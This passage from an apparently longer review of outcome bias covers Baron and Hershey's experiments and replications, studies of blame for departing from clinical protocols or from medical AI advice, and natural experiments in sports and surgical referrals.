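The sample was small, at twenty students, and they may have suspected that the physician knew more than the text stated. The gap was smaller for patients' decisions than for physicians', which is consistent with that possibility, but it did not disappear. Baron and Hershey ran four more experiments, partly to address such objections.

Experiment 3 used gambles, because a gambler facing a fair roulette wheel has no private information. In one case, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so taking it is at least defensible. Forty students rated the decision to gamble on a scale from −30 to 30. Their average rating was 7.5 when the man won and −6.5 when he lost. Across all the gambles, the gap between ratings for wins and losses was 9.9 points.

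The students' ratings also depended on the result of a gamble the man had turned down. When he took the $200, they rated the choice at 15.1 if he learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if he learned that it would have won. Similarly, a valve operator who waits might look worse if engineers later find that opening the valve would have saved the vessel.

Experiment 2 tested the suggestion that a bad outcome makes the arguments against a decision stand out. After rating each decision, 41 students rated the importance of the arguments for and against it. When a physician had chosen surgery, students rated the favourable arguments as more important after a success. They did not do so when the patient had chosen or when the decision was about a test, although the outcome still affected their ratings of those decisions. The explanation can therefore account for only part of the effect.

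One pair of cases in that experiment is close to a departure from normal practice. A woman has a 5 per cent chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reaches 20 per cent. An X-ray would detect 80 per cent of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy patients. After a positive result, the chance of cancer would be

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

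This is still below 20 per cent, so the X-ray could not have changed the treatment, and the physician was right to skip it. The students rated that decision −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. They rated a physician who ordered the useless X-ray much higher, at 16.8 and 11.2. In Experiment 4, the students again disapproved of skipping the X-ray in the same cases, but the outcome hardly affected their ratings (−10.5 and −11.0). People may dislike it when someone skips a check, whether or not it could have helped and regardless of the outcome.

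Some students might have understood "a bad decision" to mean one that ended badly. In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey therefore also asked 29 students to predict the physician's future competence as a decision maker, on a scale from 0 to 100. They explained that somebody else performed the procedures, so a death could not reflect on the physician's skill as a surgeon. They also discarded the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. The remaining differences between ratings after good and bad outcomes were small, at 2.9 points on the 60-point decision scale and 3.4 points on the competence scale. Students whose decision ratings depended more on the outcome tended to show the same pattern in their competence ratings. One participant who defended the use of outcomes wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

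In all these experiments the students saw both endings, which may have hinted that the endings were supposed to matter. In Experiment 5, each of 111 students in a class Baron taught on thinking and decision making saw only one ending. They read about a fellow student who twice chose a deck of cards for both of them, and each of them would get $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and half black, and the mix in the other, the "mystery" deck, was unknown.

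Suppose the fellow student draws from the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary one. If the first card was black, switching is sensible because the mystery deck now looks worse. If the first card was red, the mystery deck looks better, and switching is a small mistake. The loser therefore decided better than the winner. Yet 13 of the 29 participants who read about the winner became more willing to let that person decide for them, and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 less. The outcome outweighed evidence that pointed the other way, though about half of each group did not change their answer.

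### The same case in larger samples

Two much larger studies have since used the heart operation case, and both showed each participant only one ending. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a preregistered replication, in which the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. It used four versions of the case, with either the physician or the patient deciding and the operation either succeeding or failing. The differences between ratings after success and after failure were large, with d = 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Ratings also varied almost twice as widely after failure as after success.

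The design may have enlarged these gaps. Before giving a rating, participants had to correctly answer several questions about the case, including whether the operation had succeeded. This drew their attention to the outcome, which a fair judge should set aside.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) designed the second study, *Twin-2K-500*, mainly to provide data for testing language models that imitate individual respondents. They surveyed 2,058 people in the United States on more than 500 questions. The survey included the heart operation, but the two versions gave different risks. Participants who read of a success learned that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation, while those who read of a death learned that 2 per cent do. On the facts available beforehand, the physician whose patient died had made the safer choice, and a fair judge should have rated it at least as highly. Participants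 gave the successful physician 1.66 and the other 0.88, so the gap of 0.78 probably understates the effect of the outcome. When the same people judged the same version again about a month later, the gap was 0.60.

| Study and decision maker | Endings each person saw | After success | After failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician | Both | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | Both | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
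| *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, physician | One | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, patient | One | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, physician, first survey | One | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Toubia and colleagues, physician, repeat survey | One | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

All these ratings use scales from −3 to 3, with slightly different wording. The average after a failure is above zero in every row but the first. Most people in the larger samples did not condemn the physician whose patient died, though the death usually weakened their approval.

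The language models in the dataset showed no significant gap, rating the physician's decision as correct or clearly correct whether the operation succeeded or failed. This may reflect a general tendency to favour medicine more than resistance to bias. On another question, 4 per cent of the models' answers and 45 per cent of the human answers refused a vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but prevented a 10 per cent risk.

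### Whether people think outcomes should count

The evidence has become weaker for the view, often presented by researchers, that outcome bias is a failure by people's own standards. In Experiment 4, only four students were left out entirely for saying that outcomes should count toward both the quality of a decision and the physician's competence. In the 2023 replication, only 44 of 705 participants said the outcome should not count. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96), but nearly everyone else was applying a standard they accepted.

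One likely reason for the difference is that the students in 1988 had just rated identical decisions with opposite endings, so they could see what the question was about. Someone who has read only that a patient died has less reason to notice that the death is irrelevant. If so, the objection to judging by outcomes has to rest on the argument that the outcome adds nothing once the judge has all the decision maker's information, not on what people say when asked.

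Participants in the replication also rated whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead with the operation. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The question resembles the substitution test, in which a reviewer asks whether a comparable peer in the same circumstances could have acted the same way. Reviewers who apply the test by imagining the peer may let the outcome influence their answer without noticing.

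### Ethics, responsibility and blame

A physician's decision to take a reasonable risk may seem unwise if the patient dies. Gino, Moore and Bazerman argued in *No Harm, No Foul* (2009) that outcomes also affect ethical judgement. In several studies, they reported, people judged the same questionable behaviour less ethical, and punished it more, when it happened to end badly.

Gino and Bazerman also wrote a 2010 paper on the same subject with Shu, but it has not held up. Its Study 2 reported that chance outcomes changed how ethical a decision seemed, especially when the victim was identified. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), including Bazerman, repeated the study in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, and their main preregistered analysis did not confirm the result. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote "I have lost faith in the paper's claims" in Many Co-Authors' *Nameless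 Plus Harmless = Blameless*, a page where the paper's authors disclose who handled its data. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

This does not refute the 2009 paper, but it is a reason to give more weight to work by other teams. Aiyer, Chan and Feldman (2024) repeated and extended the 2009 research in *Outcome Bias in Evaluations of Ethical Decisions*, which is the place to start for anyone relying on the finding about ethical judgments. The medical and gambling results do not depend on either of Gino's papers.

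Research on responsibility is older and larger. In 1966, Elaine Walster reported that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Jennifer Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis of the many studies that followed found that people on average attribute more responsibility for a severe outcome than for a mild one. But "responsible" can refer to deserved punishment, as Baron and Hershey point out, and it can also refer to credit. In the 2023 replication, participants held the decision maker more responsible after a success (6.01 on a seven-point scale) than after a failure (5.51). A higher responsibility rating therefore does not by itself show that people think worse of the decision.

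In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), the philosophers Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery asked people directly about blame. When different people judged a lucky and an unlucky person, they blamed the unlucky one more. When the same people compared the two, the great majority found them equally blameworthy, though judgements about punishment still depended more on the outcome. Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck largely disappears on reflection, because most people do not have the conflicting intuitions that philosophers attribute to them.

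They also attribute the effect among separate judges to how likely the harm seemed. People who read that harm had occurred thought it had been more likely, and so judged the person more negligent. This is hindsight bias, and it leaves open whether outcomes directly affect blame.

Another possible explanation for the comparison result is that people who see two matching cases side by side guess that the experimenter is checking their consistency. The students in Experiment 1 also saw both endings and still favoured the successes, but their questionnaire placed the matching cases as far apart as possible. It seems that people can ignore the outcome when a comparison makes it obvious that they should, but often do not when they see a single case. A disciplinary board normally sees a single case, and practical tests are needed to find out whether comparison could help it.

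### Permitted choices

Almost none of these experiments included a procedure that told the decision-maker what to do, and this is their most important difference from the valve case. The physician was free to operate or not, and the gambler could take either option. A written rule might make judgements steadier, because it gives judges a standard that does not change with the result. It might also make them less steady. If a bad outcome brings to mind the arguments against a decision, a broken rule is an obvious one, and the manager may hardly think of it after a good outcome.

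The 2023 replication offers weak evidence for the second possibility. Some participants objected that the physician had no right to make the decision for the patient, in effect accusing the physician of breaking a rule. Among participants who explained their rating of the physician, 29 of 175 raised ethical concerns like this after a failure, compared with 16 of 177 after a success. The physician made the decision in the same way in both versions. However, the numbers are small, and the researchers did not set out to test this.

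Neither the 1988 experiments on medical decisions nor the replication included a group that rated the heart operation without knowing how it ended. The gap between ratings after success and after failure could therefore mean that people punish bad luck, reward good luck or both. If most of the gap comes from leniency after success, a plant that makes its disciplinary hearings fairer will still overlook reckless operators who depart from procedure and have so far been lucky.

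Baron and Hershey describe an older experiment that did involve poor practice. Mitchell and Kalb (1981) had nurses read about a colleague's lapses, such as leaving a bed rail down, after which the patient either fell out of bed or came to no harm. The outcome affected how likely the nurses thought an accident had been and how responsible they held the colleague. But the text did not state the risk. A fall could suggest that the patient had been restless or confused, which the colleague at the bedside might have noticed, so the harsher judgements may have been partly justified.

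## Experiments on judging people who depart from a protocol or a computer's advice

Few experiments on judging decisions involve a broken rule, and several of those that do keep the outcome the same. Those experiments can measure how much people object to the departure, but not how much the outcome affects their judgment.

### Colleagues in a hospital

Parker and Lawton (2000), in *Judging the use of clinical protocols by fellow professionals*, asked 310 British doctors, nurses and midwives to judge a colleague in each of nine invented scenarios. The colleague followed a protocol in three scenarios, deliberately broke one in another three, and improvised in the rest because no protocol existed. Each kind of behaviour was followed once by a good outcome for the patient, once by a poor one (avoidable discomfort) and once by a bad one (longer and more serious discomfort, but never death). Different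 participants saw the same story with different endings.

The participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was and how likely they would be to report the colleague to a superior. They were most likely to report a broken protocol, less likely to report improvisation and least likely to report compliance. They were also more likely to report a bad outcome than a poor one, and a poor outcome than a good one. Behaviour had the larger effect. The published test statistics imply a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.43 for behaviour and 0.24 for the outcome. The figure for behaviour is harder to interpret, because the surgical stories about following and breaking a protocol describe different tasks, and some of the difference between them may come from the tasks.

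The outcome can affect people's responses for good reasons as well as through bias. A hospital needs to hear about an injured patient whoever is at fault, so staff have good reason to report more often when a patient is harmed. The outcome can also be evidence of how carefully someone acted. In one scenario, a patient needs a transfusion of her own stored blood, and the protocol requires two members of staff to check it. The nurse's colleagues are busy with an emergency, so the nurse checks the blood carefully alone and gives it. In the bad version, the blood is the wrong type. A careful check should usually catch that, so a reader may reasonably doubt that the check was as careful as described.

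The ratings of appropriateness are harder to reconcile with the idea that success turns a rule-breaker into a hero. Parker and Lawton found that midwives disapproved of violations even when the patient did well. But in a story like the transfusion, a good outcome means only that nothing went wrong, whereas the valve operator saved a vessel that waiting might have destroyed. Midwives might be more forgiving of a colleague who had rescued someone by departing from protocol.

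Doctors considered violations less inappropriate than nurses and midwives did, and were less willing to report them. Even for a violation with a bad outcome, doctors' average likelihood of reporting was 2.97 on a five-point scale, just under the midpoint. Doctors may see protocols as a threat to their professional judgement, or may dislike informing on colleagues. Either way, a reviewer who applies the substitution test by asking "a comparable peer" could get a different answer from a doctor than from a midwife.

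The survey also suggests that, among peers at least, following the protocol is the safer side of the double bind. Staff of all three professions said they were unlikely to report a colleague who had followed a protocol, even when the patient suffered as a result. In one scenario, a patient is in discomfort while a nurse waits a long time for a doctor to give the first dose of an intravenous drug. The nurse is capable of giving it, but the protocol allows only a doctor to do so. Because such cases are seldom reported, the hospital has less chance to correct protocols that do harm. The harms in these scenarios were small, however, and staff might have less sympathy for a colleague who let a patient die by following a protocol.

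The participants were volunteers from three hospital trusts, just over half of those the researchers approached. They said only what they would do. The survey dates from 1998, when clinical protocols were still spreading through British hospitals, so staff may now be more used to them.

### Expert reviewers and severe injuries

Formal reviews often ask experts whether care met the accepted standard, which may be unwritten. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists summaries of 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a patient who had recovered now suffered permanent harm, or the reverse. According to the US patient-safety agency's summary of the study, reviewers were about 30 per cent more likely to judge the care substandard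 when the injury was severe.

Professional experience therefore did not protect the reviewers, even though they were judging the kind of work they did themselves. A defender could say that severity is a clue, since permanent brain damage may mean the oxygen ran short for longer than the summary says. That inference would be wrong in the altered cases, where the researchers had invented the injury, but reviewers could not tell which cases those were, and the same inference might be correct in a real inquiry. The experiment does show that two panels reading the same account of the same care can reach different verdicts because of the injury alone.

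Since every patient in the study came to some harm, it cannot show whether reviewers also overlook poor care when no harm follows. The experiments on the heart operation left the same question open, but Mitchell and Kalb's study of nurses included a group that did not know the outcome. Compared with that group, nurses who knew the outcome judged probability and responsibility differently, most clearly when the patient had come to harm. They also blamed the colleague's own qualities more and the circumstances less. Lipshitz and Barak (1995), in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, likewise found that failure affected Israeli officers' evaluations of military decisions more than success did.

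So most of the distortion seems to come from harshness after failure. Leniency after success is still a problem for a plant, because successes are much more common than failures. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers count a near-miss, in which chance helped to avert a failure, as a success. The managers then feel safer about the situation, although the statistical risk may be no lower. A manager whose project was saved by luck can then receive the same approval as one whose project was never in danger.

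### Mechanics and an unapproved tool

Cromie and Bott (2016) studied rule-breaking in aircraft maintenance, where a disciplinary decision can depend heavily on the reasons for the departure. *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, by Cromie, presents one of the scenarios, in which George, a junior technician, uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, which costs the company $200,000. The disciplinary options range from no discipline, through a verbal warning and two grades of written warning, to dismissal.

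The participants then learn more about the situation. The company keeps only one of the correct tools because it is expensive. Another unit was using it, and George would have had to wait an hour. George had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved tool. Before leaving for a safety meeting, the manager had said, "that task better be done when I get back". That morning, George had received a doctor's letter asking for further tests on a lump.

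Most of these facts bear on whether George could reasonably have followed the rule. The letter is different, because worry can explain a slip, such as picking up the wrong tool, better than it can explain a deliberate choice. Cromie concludes that the staff reasoned broadly in line with a just culture but started from different levels of discipline. Staff in Europe were less punitive than staff in North America, and long-serving employees were less punitive than newer ones. Managers were less punitive than operational staff, although one might expect fellow workers to be more lenient. The starting level also varied between the company's sites.

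The damage to the part stayed at $200,000, so it is unclear how much of the discipline was for breaking the rule and how much was for the damage. A follow-up study could tell half of the participants that George used the same tool and damaged nothing. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, which reports interviews and surveys at several airlines, has the same limitation. Pilots and managers disagreed about how their companies decide culpability, but the researchers did not ask them to judge the same act with different outcomes.

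### Overruling a computer

A computer's recommendation is usually advice and not a rule, but anyone who rejects it leaves a record of the alternative, which a critic can point to if things go badly. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) asked students to judge a doctor who had or had not used a computer aid, and whose diagnosis was right or wrong. When the doctor had used the aid, students gave less credit for a right diagnosis and less blame for a wrong one. In a second experiment, where the diagnosis was always wrong, doctors who followed the aid's advice received less blame, while those who rejected it received about as much as doctors who had used no aid.

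Legal scholars had a different worry about AI. They expected malpractice law to discourage physicians from following its recommendations for nonstandard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this by asking 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. The advice was for either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician's decision harmed the patient in every version. Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference to their judgments.

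*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on expert physicians instead of juries. In the scenario, a physician treating a patient with ovarian cancer consults the hospital's AI system and chooses between a standard and a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the patient gets worse. Participants imagined a malpractice case and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision in the circumstances. This measure is close to the substitution test.

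A physician who rejects a standard recommendation departs from both the computer and normal practice, while one who rejects a nonstandard recommendation departs only from the computer. It helps to arrange the average ratings that way:

| What the physician did | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI and gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed the AI and gave a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
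| Rejected the AI and gave the standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the AI and gave a nonstandard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Americans rated physicians 0.42 points higher for agreeing with the AI, whichever dose they gave, and 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. So they objected to both kinds of departure, and slightly more to overruling the AI. German adults gave more weight to the standard dose. German physicians hardly lowered their ratings for a nonstandard dose if the AI had recommended it, but did lower them when the physician had chosen it against the AI's advice.

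Every average in the table is on the favorable side of the midpoint, 4, even though every patient got worse and the participants knew that the physician's decision was the cause. The ratings might have been higher still if the patient had recovered, but the experiment did not test this.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent in all three groups. That is convincing for the American adults, because the plausible range for the difference runs only from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting to 0.36 in favour of accepting. For the German physicians, the range extends to 0.67 points in favour of accepting, nearly as large as the 0.72-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice. German physicians may well prefer colleagues to follow the computer even when its advice is nonstandard. The final samples were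 also much smaller than the number of people who took part. Of 2,291 American participants, for instance, only 1,202 completed the survey and passed the attention checks, under rules the researchers had set in advance.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

The problem is worse for radiologists, because an AI system may have marked the abnormality they missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9 per cent of participants held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50.0 per cent when the AI had missed it too. For a lung cancer,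 the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent.

This is not outcome bias, because the patient's condition was the same in both versions and the AI's warning was available before the radiologist decided. A warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again, but how much more depends on how often the warnings are wrong. A juror who isn't told this knows only that the AI was right this time, which the radiologist could not know.

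When some participants read that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. This removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI, so participants seem to have treated an unreliable warning as no warning. That probably goes too far. Most scans show no bleed, so a warning that is right half the time still makes a bleed much more likely. The radiologist's own reading of the scan may lower the probability again, but a possible brain bleed deserves serious attention even when its probability is well below half.

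A follow-up by Bernstein and four colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, kept the mistake and the harm the same but changed how the radiologist worked. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, gives a sample of 282 people. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, but only 53 per cent thought so when the radiologist reviewed it twice. A juror may take the second review as a sign of independent judgement, and anyone assessing the radiologist's conduct ex ante should consider it. But a hospital could adopt a second review mainly to influence juries, and a hurried one may not find many more bleeds. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, the second review may not protect the radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

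In these experiments, jurors blame physicians more for departing from the advice, even when the harm is the same. The experiments don't cover physicians who correctly overrule the computer, because an unharmed patient has no grounds to sue. If half of an AI's warnings are false, a radiologist who dismisses them will often be correct, but nobody has measured how much credit jurors or hospital managers would give the radiologist for that.

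### Whether breaking a rule makes the outcome matter more

The manager in the valve case may be reacting to the broken rule and the broken vent line separately, or the broken rule may make the damage count for more. One reason to expect the second is Kahneman and Miller's 1986 argument that people more easily imagine an alternative to an exceptional action than to a routine one. In one of their examples, hitchhikers rob two drivers, one who almost never picks up hitchhikers and one who often does. Most people expected the first driver to feel more regret, but most also expected others to criticise the second driver more, so being able to imagine an alternative more easily does not always lead to more blame. Similarly, an operator who departs from procedure for the first time may regret a failure more than a habitual rule-breaker would, but be blamed less for it.

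Parker and Lawton's survey combined every kind of behaviour with every outcome, so it directly tested whether breaking a protocol makes people more sensitive to the outcome. If it does, a bad result should have increased reporting more after a violation than after compliance. The survey found no significant difference of this kind, and the effects of the violation and the harm added together.

Lipshitz ran a purer test with Israeli officers, who judged four versions of one military case. The officer in the case either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation called for, and each choice either succeeded or failed. In Reason's terms, the disobedient officer committed a correct violation. Participants rated both the decision and the officer higher when the action succeeded. The outcome's effect on rewards, punishments and ratings of the decision process also depended on whether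 the officer had obeyed, and it seems to have been smaller for the officer who disobeyed. Participants did, however, rate the obedient officer higher on discipline.

Marshall and Mowen (1993) found the opposite in an experiment about a salesperson who had to choose between two possible customers, one of whom was much more likely to buy. A planning department had recommended the likelier customer. Participants rated the decision to follow the recommendation about the same whether or not the sale went through, but they rated the decision to pursue the other customer much higher if it produced a sale.

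The two results fit together if people are swayed by the outcome when a choice seems unsound, rather than when it breaks a rule. The salesperson who ignored the recommendation also made the worse bet, while the officer who ignored the order made the better one. This is a guess, since it rests on only two experiments in very different settings. If it is right, a plant could protect operators from outcome bias by establishing, before anyone discusses the damage, whether the departure made sense given the readings available.

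Part of the effect on the salesperson's ratings may be reasonable. Many participants said afterwards that the salesperson could have been right to ignore the department if he or she had inside information, and a sale to the unlikely customer is some evidence of such information. Someone who departs from a recommendation may have had a reason that the judge cannot see, while someone who follows it needs no such reason, so the outcome can reveal more about the person who departs. This does not justify the participants' broader ratings of the salesperson's ability, effort and promotion prospects, which depended only on whether the sale went through, not on how good the choice had been.

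Lipshitz and Barak expected the outcome to have more effect when norms conflict, and less when they are clear. Norms conflict when, for example, an order calls for one action and the situation for another. After officers read about a decision and its result, the expected pattern appeared in what they said they would do themselves, but not in how they evaluated the decision. Conflicting norms may therefore affect what people learn from a departure more than how they judge it. An operator who hears that a colleague skipped the second gauge and saved the vessel may copy the colleague, even if the supervisors who review the case are no more swayed by the result than usual.

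Loyalty can override these effects. In *The one-of-us effect in decision evaluation*, Lipshitz and colleagues (2001) asked Arab and Jewish participants to judge operations by Arab or Jewish underground groups against the British authorities in Palestine. Participants mostly rewarded decision makers from their own side and punished those from the other, whether the operation had succeeded or failed. Their ratings of the decision process were less partisan. A panel of fellow professionals might similarly ignore a bad outcome out of loyalty. This would look like fairness in any single case, and the loyalty would become visible only if the panel also judged outsiders.

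No experiment seems to have independently varied whether a control-room operator or pilot departed from procedure and how things turned out. The nearest setting is a dam. *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* describes experiments in which a manager holds back excess water instead of releasing it. The researchers varied the chance of rain, so that holding the water was either the better or the worse bet, and separately varied whether heavy rain fell. Mowen and Stone (1992) used a similar case, in which releasing the water would certainly cause minor flooding and holding it risked a major flood. Participants rated the decision to hold the water much lower after a flood if it had been the wrong decision, but about the same with or without a flood if it had been the right one. The manager broke no procedure, however, and the participants played residents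 living below the dam, who have more reason than a supervisor to care about the outcome.

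## Records of reward and punishment where luck decided the result

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge fictional people. The participants had little at stake and only a few sentences to go on, so the outcome may have influenced them more than it would influence a manager who knew the job and the worker. To test this, economists look for real cases in which people did nearly the same thing but luck made some succeed and others fail, then check what employers, coaches or clients did next. Economists call these comparisons natural experiments because the outcomes vary by chance rather than by an experimenter's design.

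The method also deals with actor information, which complicated many of the laboratory results. If only luck separates the successes from the failures, the people who failed had, on average, the same skill and private knowledge as those who succeeded. The result is then not evidence of skill or knowledge, and an evaluator who treats the two groups differently is responding to luck. It is hard to establish that only luck separates the groups, so researchers check that both had similar records beforehand and that evaluators were not already treating them differently.

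### Close games

A basketball team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one. Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price relied on this in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), which used data from more than 20,000 games to study whether NBA coaches changed their starting line-up for the next game. Coaches were noticeably more likely to make a change after losing by a point than after winning by one. Yet, as Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, the two groups of teams had won almost the same share of their previous five games and went on to win almost the same share of their next five.

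Price found that coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change the line-up after a narrow loss than after a narrow win. According to BYU's press release *Moral victories might spare you from losing again*, they changed it after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, a gap of about eight percentage points. Starting from a quarter, a 17 per cent increase would be a gap of about four points.

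A coach might still have seen something in a narrow loss that the score does not show. Opponents' free throws are a better test, because a coach has almost no influence over whether they go in. When opponents made 80 per cent of them instead of 70, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. The effect is tiny, but with about 25 free throws a game, the extra luck adds only two or three points and seldom changes who wins. Betting markets did not predict this luck, so coaches probably could not have either. The three economists estimate that hasty changes cause each team about one extra loss per season.

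*Replication* (2023) confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. The bias had weakened over time in some of these settings.

In an earlier working paper with almost the same title, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) examined how often teams passed the ball instead of running with it in 5,661 games of American football over 25 seasons. Teams kept to their usual balance more than twice as closely after a win as after a loss, and some of this difference remained when the games were close. Coaches also changed the attack after the defence had played badly. That could occasionally make sense, since a team with a weak defence has to score more, but it would also be expected if coaches were reacting to the overall result.

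The working paper includes a model of the mistake. A coach is unsure which of two game plans suits the team better. A rational coach takes the prior odds that the current plan is the better one and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the final margin would be if it were. The margin already shows who won, so the win itself adds nothing. A biased coach counts it anyway, using some factor k greater than 1. If we ignore the chance that the better plan changes between games, the model comes to this:

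odds after a win = prior odds × likelihood ratio × k

odds after a loss = prior odds × likelihood ratio ÷ k

Suppose a close game leaves a rational coach 55 per cent confident in the current plan, whichever team won. If k is 1.5, a biased coach will be 65 per cent confident after a one-point win and 45 per cent confident after a one-point loss, and will drop the plan only after the loss. The researchers looked for the sudden jump in changes of plan that this bias would produce between narrow wins and narrow losses. A disciplinary board that counts the same failure twice is also using a k greater than 1.

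These coaches were mostly judging their own plans. As Lefgren and his co-authors point out, it is easier to criticize other people's choices, so the bias is more striking in self-evaluation. But changing a line-up is not quite a punishment, and a manager who disciplines an operator is judging someone else.

### Shots that hit the post

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the frame of the goal. They report in The Conversation that 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. They compared scoring shots with non-scoring shots taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Journalists nevertheless gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. The scorers had not played better after the goal,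 and there was no reason to expect them to play better in the next match.

Gauriot and Page treat this as a breach of the "informativeness principle", which they credit to the economist Bengt Holmström. Under this principle, an employer may reward results, even partly lucky ones, but only to the extent that they are evidence of performance. A shot that goes in off the post is hardly better evidence of performance than one that bounces out.

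*Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance* covers reporters' ratings of 1,157 players in 43 important matches. Players received higher ratings when their team won the penalty shoot-out, even if they had not taken a penalty themselves. Shoot-outs decide drawn matches, and their results seem to be unrelated to how well the teams played beforehand. A journalist could defend crediting a player for a goal, however it went in, as part of the player's performance, but that defence fails for shoot-outs.

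*Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak* (Yashiki, 2025) applied the method to baseball, using 15,703 balls hit close to the outfield wall in the American major leagues between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 8,449 cleared the wall for a home run, the best result a batter can get, and fielders caught the other 7,254 for an out. Batters who hit the home runs were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game than batters whose balls were caught. They had been no more likely to start the previous game, and the two groups' earlier batting records were almost identical. The advantage shrank over time but lasted for at least ten games. Because "close" meant within 20 feet of the wall, some of the home runs may simply have been better hits.

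More experienced managers showed less of this bias. Yashiki suggests that experience may have made them aware of the bias, or that they knew their players better and so relied less on the latest result. If the second explanation is right, a supervisor who has watched an operator for years should be less swayed by one broken vent line than a manager who has only the incident report.

The reward for good luck also differs between people. In *Skin Tone Penalties*, Woo-Mora and Kamel (2026) analysed more than 76,000 shots in seven European football leagues, focusing on those that finished within about one ball's circumference of the edge of the goal. Narrowly scoring instead of narrowly missing raised a player's match rating by 0.57 standard deviations on average. The increase was 0.81 for light-skinned players and 0.45 for dark-skinned ones. An algorithm produced the ratings and may well award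 points for goals as such, but that would not explain the gap between light- and dark-skinned players. Journalists' ratings showed nearly the same gap. Yashiki likewise found that baseball managers rewarded the luck of white players more.

### Surgeons after a patient's death

Physicians in the United States can usually choose which surgeon to refer a patient to, so their referrals over time reflect their opinion of each surgeon. Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, used claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, to see how referrals to a surgeon changed after a patient died within seven days of an operation. Sarsons matched these surgeons with others of the same sex who had performed much the same procedure on similar patients without a death. Sarsons also separately examined unexpected successes, in which one of the very riskiest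 patients survived and was not readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

The table gives the change in the number of patients the referring physician sent each quarter, relative to the matched surgeons. The effects are for physicians and surgeons who had only recently begun working together.

| Surgeon | After a death | After an unexpected success |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.22 | +0.25 |
| Women | −0.60 | +0.15 |

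These changes are large, since the surgeons had been receiving only about 0.65 patients a quarter from that physician just before the death. They do not prove outcome bias, because a death, unlike a ball hitting a post, may not be due to luck alone. Sarsons found that surgeons who had lost one patient were more likely to lose another, so a physician has some reason to send fewer patients after a death.

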